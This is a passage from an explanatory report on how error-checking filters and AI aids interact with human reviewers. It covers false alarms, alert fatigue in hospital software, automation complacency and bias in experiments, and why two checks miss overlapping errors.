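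The experiment covers only 19 tasks in one domain, and the checked work came from a simulated AI assistant, not a person. The result might differ for errors with less obvious evidence, since a detailed explanation could either help a model find them or hide them from it. Still, people's work often comes with explanations too, such as a programmer's note on a code change. A team that tests its filter on documents alone may get a different false-alarm rate once those notes are included.

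### When reviewers run out of time

The cost calculation assumes that someone reads every flag. If reviewers don't have time to do that, false alarms also keep them from getting to some real errors, so they may catch fewer errors with a more sensitive filter.

Suppose reviewers can read 30 flags a day. A lenient filter raises 90 flags, 9 of them real. If the reviewers pick 30 at random, they will find 3 real errors on average. A stricter filter raises 25 flags, 6 of them real, and the reviewers can read them all and find all 6. The lenient filter has higher sensitivity and would score better on any test that counted detections, but reviewers using it would miss three more errors a day on average. They would have to read 60 of its flags a day to find as many errors as they do with the stricter filter.

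In the formula from the first section, this is a fall in *v*, the share of flags that people read. If reviewers can read *K* flags and the filter raises *N*, *v* can be at most *K*/*N*, which is one third for the lenient filter here. Raising sensitivity therefore often lowers *v*.

The obvious remedy is to sort the flags, with the most suspicious first. If the lenient filter is the same model with a lower threshold, its 25 most suspicious flags are the ones the strict filter would have raised. Reviewers who start at the top will find the same 6 errors and still have time for five more flags. A team can also use the filter's verdicts only to set the order of work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) tested this with one group of analysts, who received suspicious emails in the order an AI agent had chosen, with no mention of AI.

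Sorting works only if the filter is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In the restaurant experiment, Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a good recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Google's Gemma 3 showed a wider gap, averaging 75.6 and 91.3. A team should check for such a gap on its own documents before relying on the order of the queue.

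### Overridden drug alerts

Reviewers may ignore flags even when they have enough time to check them. The longest record of this comes from hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors when a drug may be unsafe because of an allergy, another drug or weak kidneys. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in which prescribers overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

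Many writers attribute this to alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss flags, even correct ones, after seeing many useless ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit that leads clinicians to overlook warnings that could have prevented harm.

But some overrides are correct, for example when an alert repeats an earlier one or the patient is a known exception, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*. Poly and colleagues report that researchers who reviewed patients' records judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The share was at least 63% for allergy alerts, but it ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts, so a hospital can learn very little from the literature about its own interaction alerts.

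Physicians may override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in one year. Their most common reasons were that they would follow the recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). If they did, most of the overridden alerts had some effect, but the reasons alone don't show whether they did.

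Two American studies allow a rough estimate of how many useful warnings doctors dismissed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts and overrode 60%. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of 496 overrides appropriate. Many of the rest exposed patients to dangerous drops in blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that can be fatal. If the sample is typical, doctors wrongly overrode about 19% of all alerts. If the alerts they accepted were all useful, they acted on 40 of every 59 useful alerts, or about two thirds.

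The same calculation gives a much worse result for alerts about drugs that can harm weak kidneys. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, doctors overrode 78% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers judged only 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, about 77 were useful, and doctors acted on 22 of those, or less than 30%. Both estimates are crude. The one for interaction alerts is probably too low, because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode the most alerts, and both would be too high if some accepted alerts were wrong. Still, the share of useful alerts that doctors heeded seems to have differed by more than a factor of two, even though the override rates were 60% and 78%.

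It is harder to tell whether the number of alerts caused the bad overrides. In the kidney study, doctors who had received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode about 70% on average. Alert fatigue could explain this difference, but so could the mix of patients. A doctor who treats many patients with long-standing kidney disease would see more alerts, many of them about drugs that the patients already take without trouble. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that overrides became more likely with each additional alert, and offers a similar explanation, since the software repeated the same warning at each refill. Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers decide how many false alarms people get.

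### Crying wolf in the laboratory

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes one such experiment. About 90% of people responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If half the alarms were true, they answered about half. The other 10% tended to answer all or none.

With a low-precision filter, this habit would make reviewers miss nearly all the errors it flags. In the example of 1,000 reports, 9 of 108 flags are real, so a reviewer who matched the odds would answer 8% of them and catch 0.75 errors on average. If the filter had a specificity of 99% and the same sensitivity, it would still detect 9 errors, but the reviewer would answer almost half of the 19 flags and catch more than 4 errors on average. Real reviewers should do better, because they can look at the flagged sentence before deciding,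 and a false alarm is often obvious. The calculation applies best to flags that give no reason or take a long time to check.

Missed errors could also damage the use of an alarm, since people who know that it misses things have to keep watching for themselves. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of false alarms and misses. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the reading went out of range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 out-of-range readings but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 out-of-range readings.

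False alarms hurt performance more than missed failures did. The researchers used a standard measure, where higher is better, to score how well each group distinguished failures from normal readings. Students without an alarm scored 3.03. Those whose alarm missed failures scored 2.61, a difference that could be chance. Those whose alarm caught every failure but also sounded falsely scored 2.04, so they did worse than the students without one.

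The students with many false alarms also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds for those whose alarm never sounded falsely. The students with many false alarms usually checked the gauge first, but still agreed with 35% of the false alarms. The students whose alarm missed failures knew they had to watch the gauge, did so, and noticed 95% of the failures it missed. Both groups with unreliable alarms did worse with the joystick than students who had no alarm.

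The exact figures should be given little weight because each group had only about eight students. The false-alarm rate was also extreme, at 80% of normal trials. But failures were common, so 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were true, a far higher precision than the 16% that Kim and colleagues achieved on real radiology reports. The students had to react within seconds while doing something else, which is more like a doctor getting a pop-up while writing a prescription than an editor going through a list of comments.

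People at work do not always behave like this. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft were on course to come too close to each other, and found that 47% were false. Yet controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond, and aircraft at those centres did not get too close to each other any more often.

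The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the difference. They were already following the aircraft, so they learned little from an alert and could judge it quickly. A radiologist who has submitted a report and opened the next scan has to go back and reread the earlier case to check a flag. False alarms should do the least harm where reviewers can check a flag quickly and still have the case in mind.

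### The sepsis alarm

In 2018, Epic, which sells medical-record software, released an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted the alarm. It calculates a risk score for every patient every 15 minutes. The alarm predicts illness rather than checking anyone's work, but it has the same problem with rare events.

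*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, reports a University of Michigan test of a sepsis alarm on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The alarm would have flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Of the flagged stays, 843, or about 12%, involved sepsis.

Even this overstates the benefit, because doctors had already recognised most of those 843 cases. Only 183 of the patients had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients to reach one whom the alarm could have helped. Counting correct flags also overstates the benefit of any other filter that checks unfinished work, because people would have fixed some of the flagged errors anyway.

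Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the two sides disagreed mainly about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

Michigan's own nurses had this problem before the study appeared. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that their hospital paused the alarm in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, because nurses reported too many alerts. The model was built on earlier patients, so it may have misclassified Covid patients as septic. But the paper also notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short, and many of those patients really were very ill. While the alarm was off, it could not catch any cases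 of sepsis.

Epic released a new version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own patients. The new version did better than the original on every measure at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

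Those figures count each patient once. An alarm that recalculates every 15 minutes can flag the same patient repeatedly, and staff have to deal with each alert. They would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap at another threshold, with a precision of 14.5% per patient and about 4% per prediction. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones would still be false. A writing or coding filter that rechecks every draft needs a similar rule, or it will raise the same false alarm each time someone saves the file.

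A much better model therefore reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Even at the site with the highest specificity, 96%, about four of every five patients the alarm flagged did not have sepsis, because fewer than 2% of the patients in the analysis had it.

### Analysts who would rather have the false alarms

Security centres, where analysts watch a company's networks for attacks, have had the same problem for years. Research has linked their many false alarms to exhaustion and burnout. Surprisingly, many of the people who work there want language models to raise more false alarms.

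Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 analysts, engineers, managers and attack testers from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. A majority argued that a model should lean toward false positives and leave the final check to a person. An analyst can review and discard a false alarm, while a missed attack may end with criminals encrypting a customer's files. As security teams hand more decisions to models, they worry less about false alarms and more about attacks the models miss.

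An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues, cited by Thurner and colleagues, supports the view that false alarms are not the main problem. Security staff in the study did not regard them as a primary issue and complained more about the gap between managers, who looked at performance figures, and analysts, who needed usable tools. However, Thurner and colleagues present the study as an exception to most of the research, and interviews can show only what people think of false alarms, not how many attacks they miss because of them.

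The preference makes sense under the cost rule above, since a missed attack can cost thousands of times as much as a wasted check. But that rule holds only while people can read what the model flags. The security chiefs in the same study described billions of alerts a day and said they had no choice but to automate. Many interviewees were also describing systems they imagined rather than ones they had used.

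One manager's experience suggests that giving a filter more context can reduce false alarms with less loss of sensitivity than a stricter threshold. A language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look like theft to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Raising the threshold until the backups passed would probably have let real thefts through too. Giving the model the backup schedule would raise its specificity with little or no loss of sensitivity.

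## Do people check less carefully when a filter is watching?

Reviewers may trust a filter too little after many false alarms. They can also trust one too much, which can lead to two different mistakes.

Automation complacency means checking less carefully because one believes an automated check is running. Suppose a radiologist writes "left" in a report about a fracture on the right, and the filter does not flag it. If the radiologist would normally reread the report but skips that step because of the filter, the error stays in. Automation bias means accepting an automated system's advice over better evidence to the contrary. For example, if the filter flags a correct report and the radiologist changes "right" to "left", even though the scan open on the screen shows the fracture on the right, following the flag has introduced a new error.

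In the formula from the first section, complacency raises *e*, the number of errors people leave in their work, and automation bias raises *n*, the number of new errors they introduce. But many psychologists call both problems automation bias. They use "omission errors" for cases where people overlook something because the machine did, and "commission errors" for cases where people follow a wrong instruction from the machine.

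### Students in a flight simulator

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both kinds of error. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong or miss events, but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

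Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave a wrong instruction for 6 and failed to announce 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same events, or 3%, so the events were easy to notice for anyone who was looking. The wrong instructions caused even more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6, or 65%, although a glance at the map or gauges would have shown that the aid was wrong.

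The students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the others. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the events the aid handled correctly, but lost 2.3 on the unannounced events and 3.9 on the wrong instructions. At these rates, the aid would have stopped helping if it had failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%.

That estimate assumes that students would have relied just as much on a worse aid. They might have relied on it less, but distrust alone didn't make them check. They guessed that the aid missed about 19% of events, when it missed 6%, and they still overlooked many of the ones it missed. In the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm missed 80% of failures noticed nearly all of the ones it missed. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may be more complacent with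 a good filter because they rarely see it fail.

### Attention or responsibility?

The most influential explanation comes from Parasuraman and Manzey, who reviewed experiments of this kind in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete for attention with the automated one. For example, a student who has to hold a joystick steady will look less often at gauges that a machine is already monitoring. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. They argue that automation bias involves similar attention processes.

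On this account, complacency is often a sensible way to use limited attention, and it causes trouble mainly when the machine fails. One of Skitka's results doesn't fit this account very well. If the aid had freed up attention, the students who had it should have done better with the joystick, but their tracking was not significantly better, and they found the work just as hard.

Another possible explanation is that people hand over responsibility to the filter. In Skitka's experiment, the students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility overlooked more events and followed more wrong instructions. They may have said this because they had relied on the aid, so the correlation doesn't show that handing over responsibility caused their errors. If divided attention is the main cause, a filter should do little harm when reviewers have enough time and only one task.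 If the main cause is that reviewers feel less responsible, more time may not help much.

### Cancers that the software missed

Most of the recent experiments test how people respond to wrong advice. Taib and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action* (2026), also tested what happens when a commercial product misses a cancer. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same cases with Lunit, a program that marks suspicious areas. Lunit did not mark 14 of the cancers. Readers detected a median of 71% of these without the program and 39% with it.

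An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that their gaze changed only when the program was wrong. This suggests that the program affected how they searched the image, not only how much evidence they needed before calling something cancer.

Still, part of the drop could come from readers reasonably requiring somewhat stronger evidence to recall a patient when the program marks nothing. If the program finds most cancers, an unmarked image is less likely to contain one. Requiring stronger evidence also prevents some false alarms. In one case in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when they worked alone, and only two did so with the program. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer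 prevalence* reports a similar tradeoff in another test, where AI support lowered readers' sensitivity by 7%, raised their specificity by 28%, and cut their time per exam from 21 seconds to 13.

The drop in the NHS test may not be the same size in an ordinary clinic. Forty of the 60 cases were cancers, and the program had missed 35% of them because the researchers deliberately included many of its failures. All readers worked without AI first, so other changes between the two sessions could have affected the comparison. But remembering the cases should have helped them the second time, so it probably doesn't explain why they found fewer cancers.

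Other mammogram experiments had similar results. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites work by Kunar and colleagues, who found that inaccurate computer markings led people to miss more cancers. People's reliance on the software also depended on what they had heard about it. A hospital that advertises its new filter as 99% accurate might therefore increase complacency, even if the figure is true.

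Comparable experiments with language-model filters are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about doctors checking text written by a model, which is a different task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Doctors reviewing the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed omissions about as often as factual errors. Without a comparison with drafts by colleagues, these low rates don't show that the doctors read less carefully because a machine had written the text.

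### Following wrong advice

The evidence on wrong advice from language models is more direct. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to work on six written cases and could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the share of cases in which the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct.

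About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some probably never saw the errors. The averages also seem to cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors would be about twice as large, or roughly 28 and 37 points.

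However, the comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of useful ones. A doctor who ignored the model would also have scored lower than one who followed good advice. The trial cannot show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done without the model. It also doesn't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

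Skitka compared different kinds of training in a second experiment with 144 students, all of whom had the automated aid. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and telling students in advance that they must verify instructions had no clear effect. But students who learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the normal training. They still overlooked just as many unannounced events. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same pattern. This makes sense because a sceptical person can check an instruction they are given, but has no sign that anything needs checking when the aid misses an event.

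Experience seems to protect people to some extent. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists in Munich on brain scans. A cerebral aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a stroke. The radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with software that marked suspected aneurysms and once without it. Half of the scans had at least one false mark. To build trust in the software, the researchers first showed the radiologists five examples in which it was right.

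The false marks made little difference to experienced readers. The three most experienced rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings, both with and without the software. The three trainees did so in 19 of 30 readings without the software and 7 of 30 with it. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of these spots with the software, compared with 9 without it.

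The trainees also benefited most from the software. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. That might be a good trade for a condition as dangerous as an aneurysm. But Kim and colleagues chose the scans for the software's correct and false marks and did not deliberately include aneurysms it had missed, so the 100% sensitivity is little evidence about complacency. Some readers remarked that the software encouraged complacency, and many assumed that its makers had tuned it to miss very little.

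Two of the radiologists also said they would feel obliged, for legal reasons, to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Better training in judging flags would not stop people from acting on flags they already doubt, because ignoring a flag leaves a record.

An earlier, much-cited experiment found larger effects, even among experts. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that the least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experts often disagree about which of two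 neighbouring categories a mammogram belongs in, which may explain why even they followed wrong suggestions so often.

These experiments used far more wrong advice than most people will get from a good product, and readers' mistakes could not harm patients. They show that people can be misled, but not how often it happens at work. *Black Box Warning* cites a study from practice in which clinicians accepted a machine's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

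A wrong flag from a text filter may be easier to reject, because the reviewer can often check it by rereading two sentences. Rereading is not enough when the flag concerns a medical judgement. In Kano, as the first section described, health workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which of the model's recommendations to follow.

### Human partners have the same effect

People also put in less effort when others share the work, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to detect brief flashes on a computer screen. In groups of three, they made more than twice as many errors as when working alone.

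In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and responded to events while the other acted as co-pilot, and both were responsible for watching the displays. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events as the students who worked alone. The average across the whole experiment was 1.85 missed events out of 6, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so adding a second person should have greatly reduced the number missed. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which may explain part of the result. But real co-pilots have other duties too, and Skitka notes that a related NASA experiment with two-person crews of pilots also found automation bias.

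Advice from people can mislead as much as advice from machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

So complacency is a poor reason to prefer a second person to a filter. Many hospitals have two nurses check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, and each nurse could check less carefully because they know the other will look. Laboratory tasks with flashes on a screen are a weak guide to the size of this effect, since a nurse who signs for a dose has more reason to be careful than a student does. The value of a second check, whether by a person or a filter, depends on both parties judging independently. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that a model can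 also lose this independence by repeating a clinician's diagnoses.

### How much complacency cancels the gain?

Suppose a document contains 100 errors and a human checker catches 80 of them. A filter then catches half of the remaining 20, leaving 10. If the checker relaxes and catches only 60, the filter still catches half of the remaining 40, leaving 20, the same number the careful checker left without a filter. The gain disappears even though the filter catches twice as many errors as before.

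More generally, let *h* be the share of errors that people catch without the filter, *h′* the share they catch once they know about it, and *r* the share of the remaining errors that the filter gets corrected. The filter makes no difference when

(1 − *h′*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *h*

which gives a break-even point of

*h′* = 1 − (1 − *h*) / (1 − *r*)

The table shows how far people's catch rate can fall before the filter stops helping.

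| Catch rate without the filter | Filter fixes 25% of the rest | Filter fixes 50% of the rest | Filter fixes 75% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 20% | The filter always helps |
| 80% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| 95% | 93% | 90% | 80% |

The more careful people are, the smaller the lapse in their checking that would cancel out a filter's benefit. If a filter fixes half of the errors people miss, the final error rate rises when someone who used to catch 95% of errors slips by more than five percentage points, whereas someone who used to catch 60% would have to slip by more than 40. The same filter could therefore reduce errors in a hurried department and increase them in a meticulous one.

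The share *r* also depends on what people do with the flags. Suppose the filter flags half of the remaining errors and, as in the first section's example, people read 60% of the flags and correctly fix 90% of the errors they read about. Then *r* is only 27%, and the break-even point for a checker who catches 80% of errors without the filter rises from 60% to about 73%.

The calculation may be too pessimistic because it uses the same filter catch rate for the newly missed errors as for the old ones. The person used to catch the newly missed errors, so they may be easier for the filter too. If the filter caught 80% of those and still caught half of the original 20, the checker's catch rate could fall to 30% before the gain disappeared.

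The NHS experiment gives some idea of whether falls of this size are realistic. When readers used the program, their miss rate on the cancers it didn't mark rose from 29% to 61%. If they acted on every correct mark, and would otherwise have missed 29% of the marked cancers too, the program would have to mark at least 52% of all cancers to reduce total misses. If the marked cancers were easier, and readers alone would have missed only 10% of them, it would have to mark about 76%. Many filters can reach these levels, at least for errors that are visible in the text. A filter with the miss rates that GPT-5.5 had on engineering requirements would not reduce total misses if engineers relaxed as much as those readers did.

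### Does skill fade?

The complacency described so far occurs while the filter is running. Over the longer term, people may also get worse at finding errors on their own. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The software marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor is looking. The researchers took colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had done without AI and compared those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

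Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large. When the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI was introduced.

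The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, and Sánchez points out that seasonal variation, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could have produced the difference. The patient mix is a particular concern because the centres used AI for only some colonoscopies in the second period. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the unassisted group would have had fewer to find. The adjustment could correct for this only if the records showed how the patients differed.

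Even if AI did cause the drop, three months of data cannot show whether it would last. The study also does not show that the doctors had lost skill. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen. If so, their performance might recover after a few weeks without one. A centre could test this by turning the software off for randomly chosen periods and measuring detection each week.

Some loss of unassisted skill might be acceptable in a hospital that always has the software running. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which similar software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The loss matters when the software is unavailable, and also when it misses something, because the doctor is then the only check left.

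## Why do two checks catch less than their separate scores suggest?

A filter can help less than expected even when people read every flag and check as carefully as before, because it may miss the same errors they do. If a doctor and a filter each miss 10% of errors, multiplying the two rates predicts that 1% of errors will get past both. That prediction is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the filter is no more likely to miss an error the doctor missed than one the doctor caught.

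Let *a* and *b* be the two miss rates, and let *r* now stand for the correlation between the misses. The share of errors that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is the extra overlap, which is zero if the misses are independent. If the two checkers have the same miss rate and *r* is 1, they miss exactly the same errors, so the second check adds nothing.

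| Each checker misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% | 0.51% |

If two checkers tend to miss the same errors, multiplying their miss rates underestimates how often both miss an error. For a given correlation, the underestimate is proportionally larger when the checkers are better. If each misses 1% of errors, a correlation of 0.1 makes shared misses about eleven times as common as independence predicts.

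Amoei and colleagues work through an example with 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the actual overlap is 2.1 times that. The correlation between their errors is still only about 0.10, which would count as weak in most contexts.

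These figures are hypothetical. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure the overlap before adopting a model. They know of no such published count for a hospital's own cases.

In this example, doubling the overlap prevents at most 8 corrections per 1,000 cases. The clinician makes 95 errors in those 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 80 of the 95. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 88. The model could therefore still prevent most of the clinician's errors, but it misses 16% of them, about twice its overall miss rate. The first section's formula requires the 16% figure, which can't be measured by testing the model alone.

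### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems safer, some had several people write the same program separately, ran all the versions at once, and took the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control parts of its wings. The method's expected benefit depended on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

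In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

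Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, only about 126 joint failures would be expected given their individual failure rates, a tenth as many.

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student handled one case and forgot the other. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and the shared ones turned up at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher's bad habit.

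The experiment used one small task, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some advocates of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that multiple versions might be less reliable than the independence assumption predicted, not that they were useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Let *θ* be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability *θ*². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

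(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

Multiplying the two checks' failure rates leaves out the variance in how likely a check is to fail from one input to the next, which adds to the chance that both fail. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee thought that unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to people checking documents. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and two checkers each miss 5% of them, while 10% are hard and each checker misses half. Each checker then misses 9.5% of errors overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. Together, that is 2.7% of all errors, about three times the 0.9% you get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

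Adding more checkers also helps less than one would expect. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs. When Eckhardt and Lee allowed for some inputs being harder than others, it took 17 programs to reach that rate.

This model assumes that all the programs come from the same pool and so tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by deliberately different methods. They showed that such programs are less likely to fail together, and in theory could do so even less often than if their failures were independent. In the formula above, *r* would then be negative, because inputs that were hard for one method would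 tend to be easy for the other. A person and a language model look like a promising pair because they work so differently.

### Why a person and a model miss the same errors

Some cases are hard for both checks. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, which found that growths in mammograms that were difficult for radiologists to diagnose were also difficult for AI. In the extreme case, an omission leaves no trace in the text, so neither a colleague nor a filter can detect it by reading.

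But people and models do not always miss the same errors. In the oncology test described earlier, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble catching the errors that specialists missed.

Training may be another source of overlap, though this explanation has the least evidence of those here. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they could pick up the same misleading rules of thumb. Amoei and colleagues, citing Mahajan and colleagues (2025), treat this as a possibility, not an established cause. Experiments have found that both doctors and models can give too much weight to early information, but that does not mean they make mistakes on the same patients.

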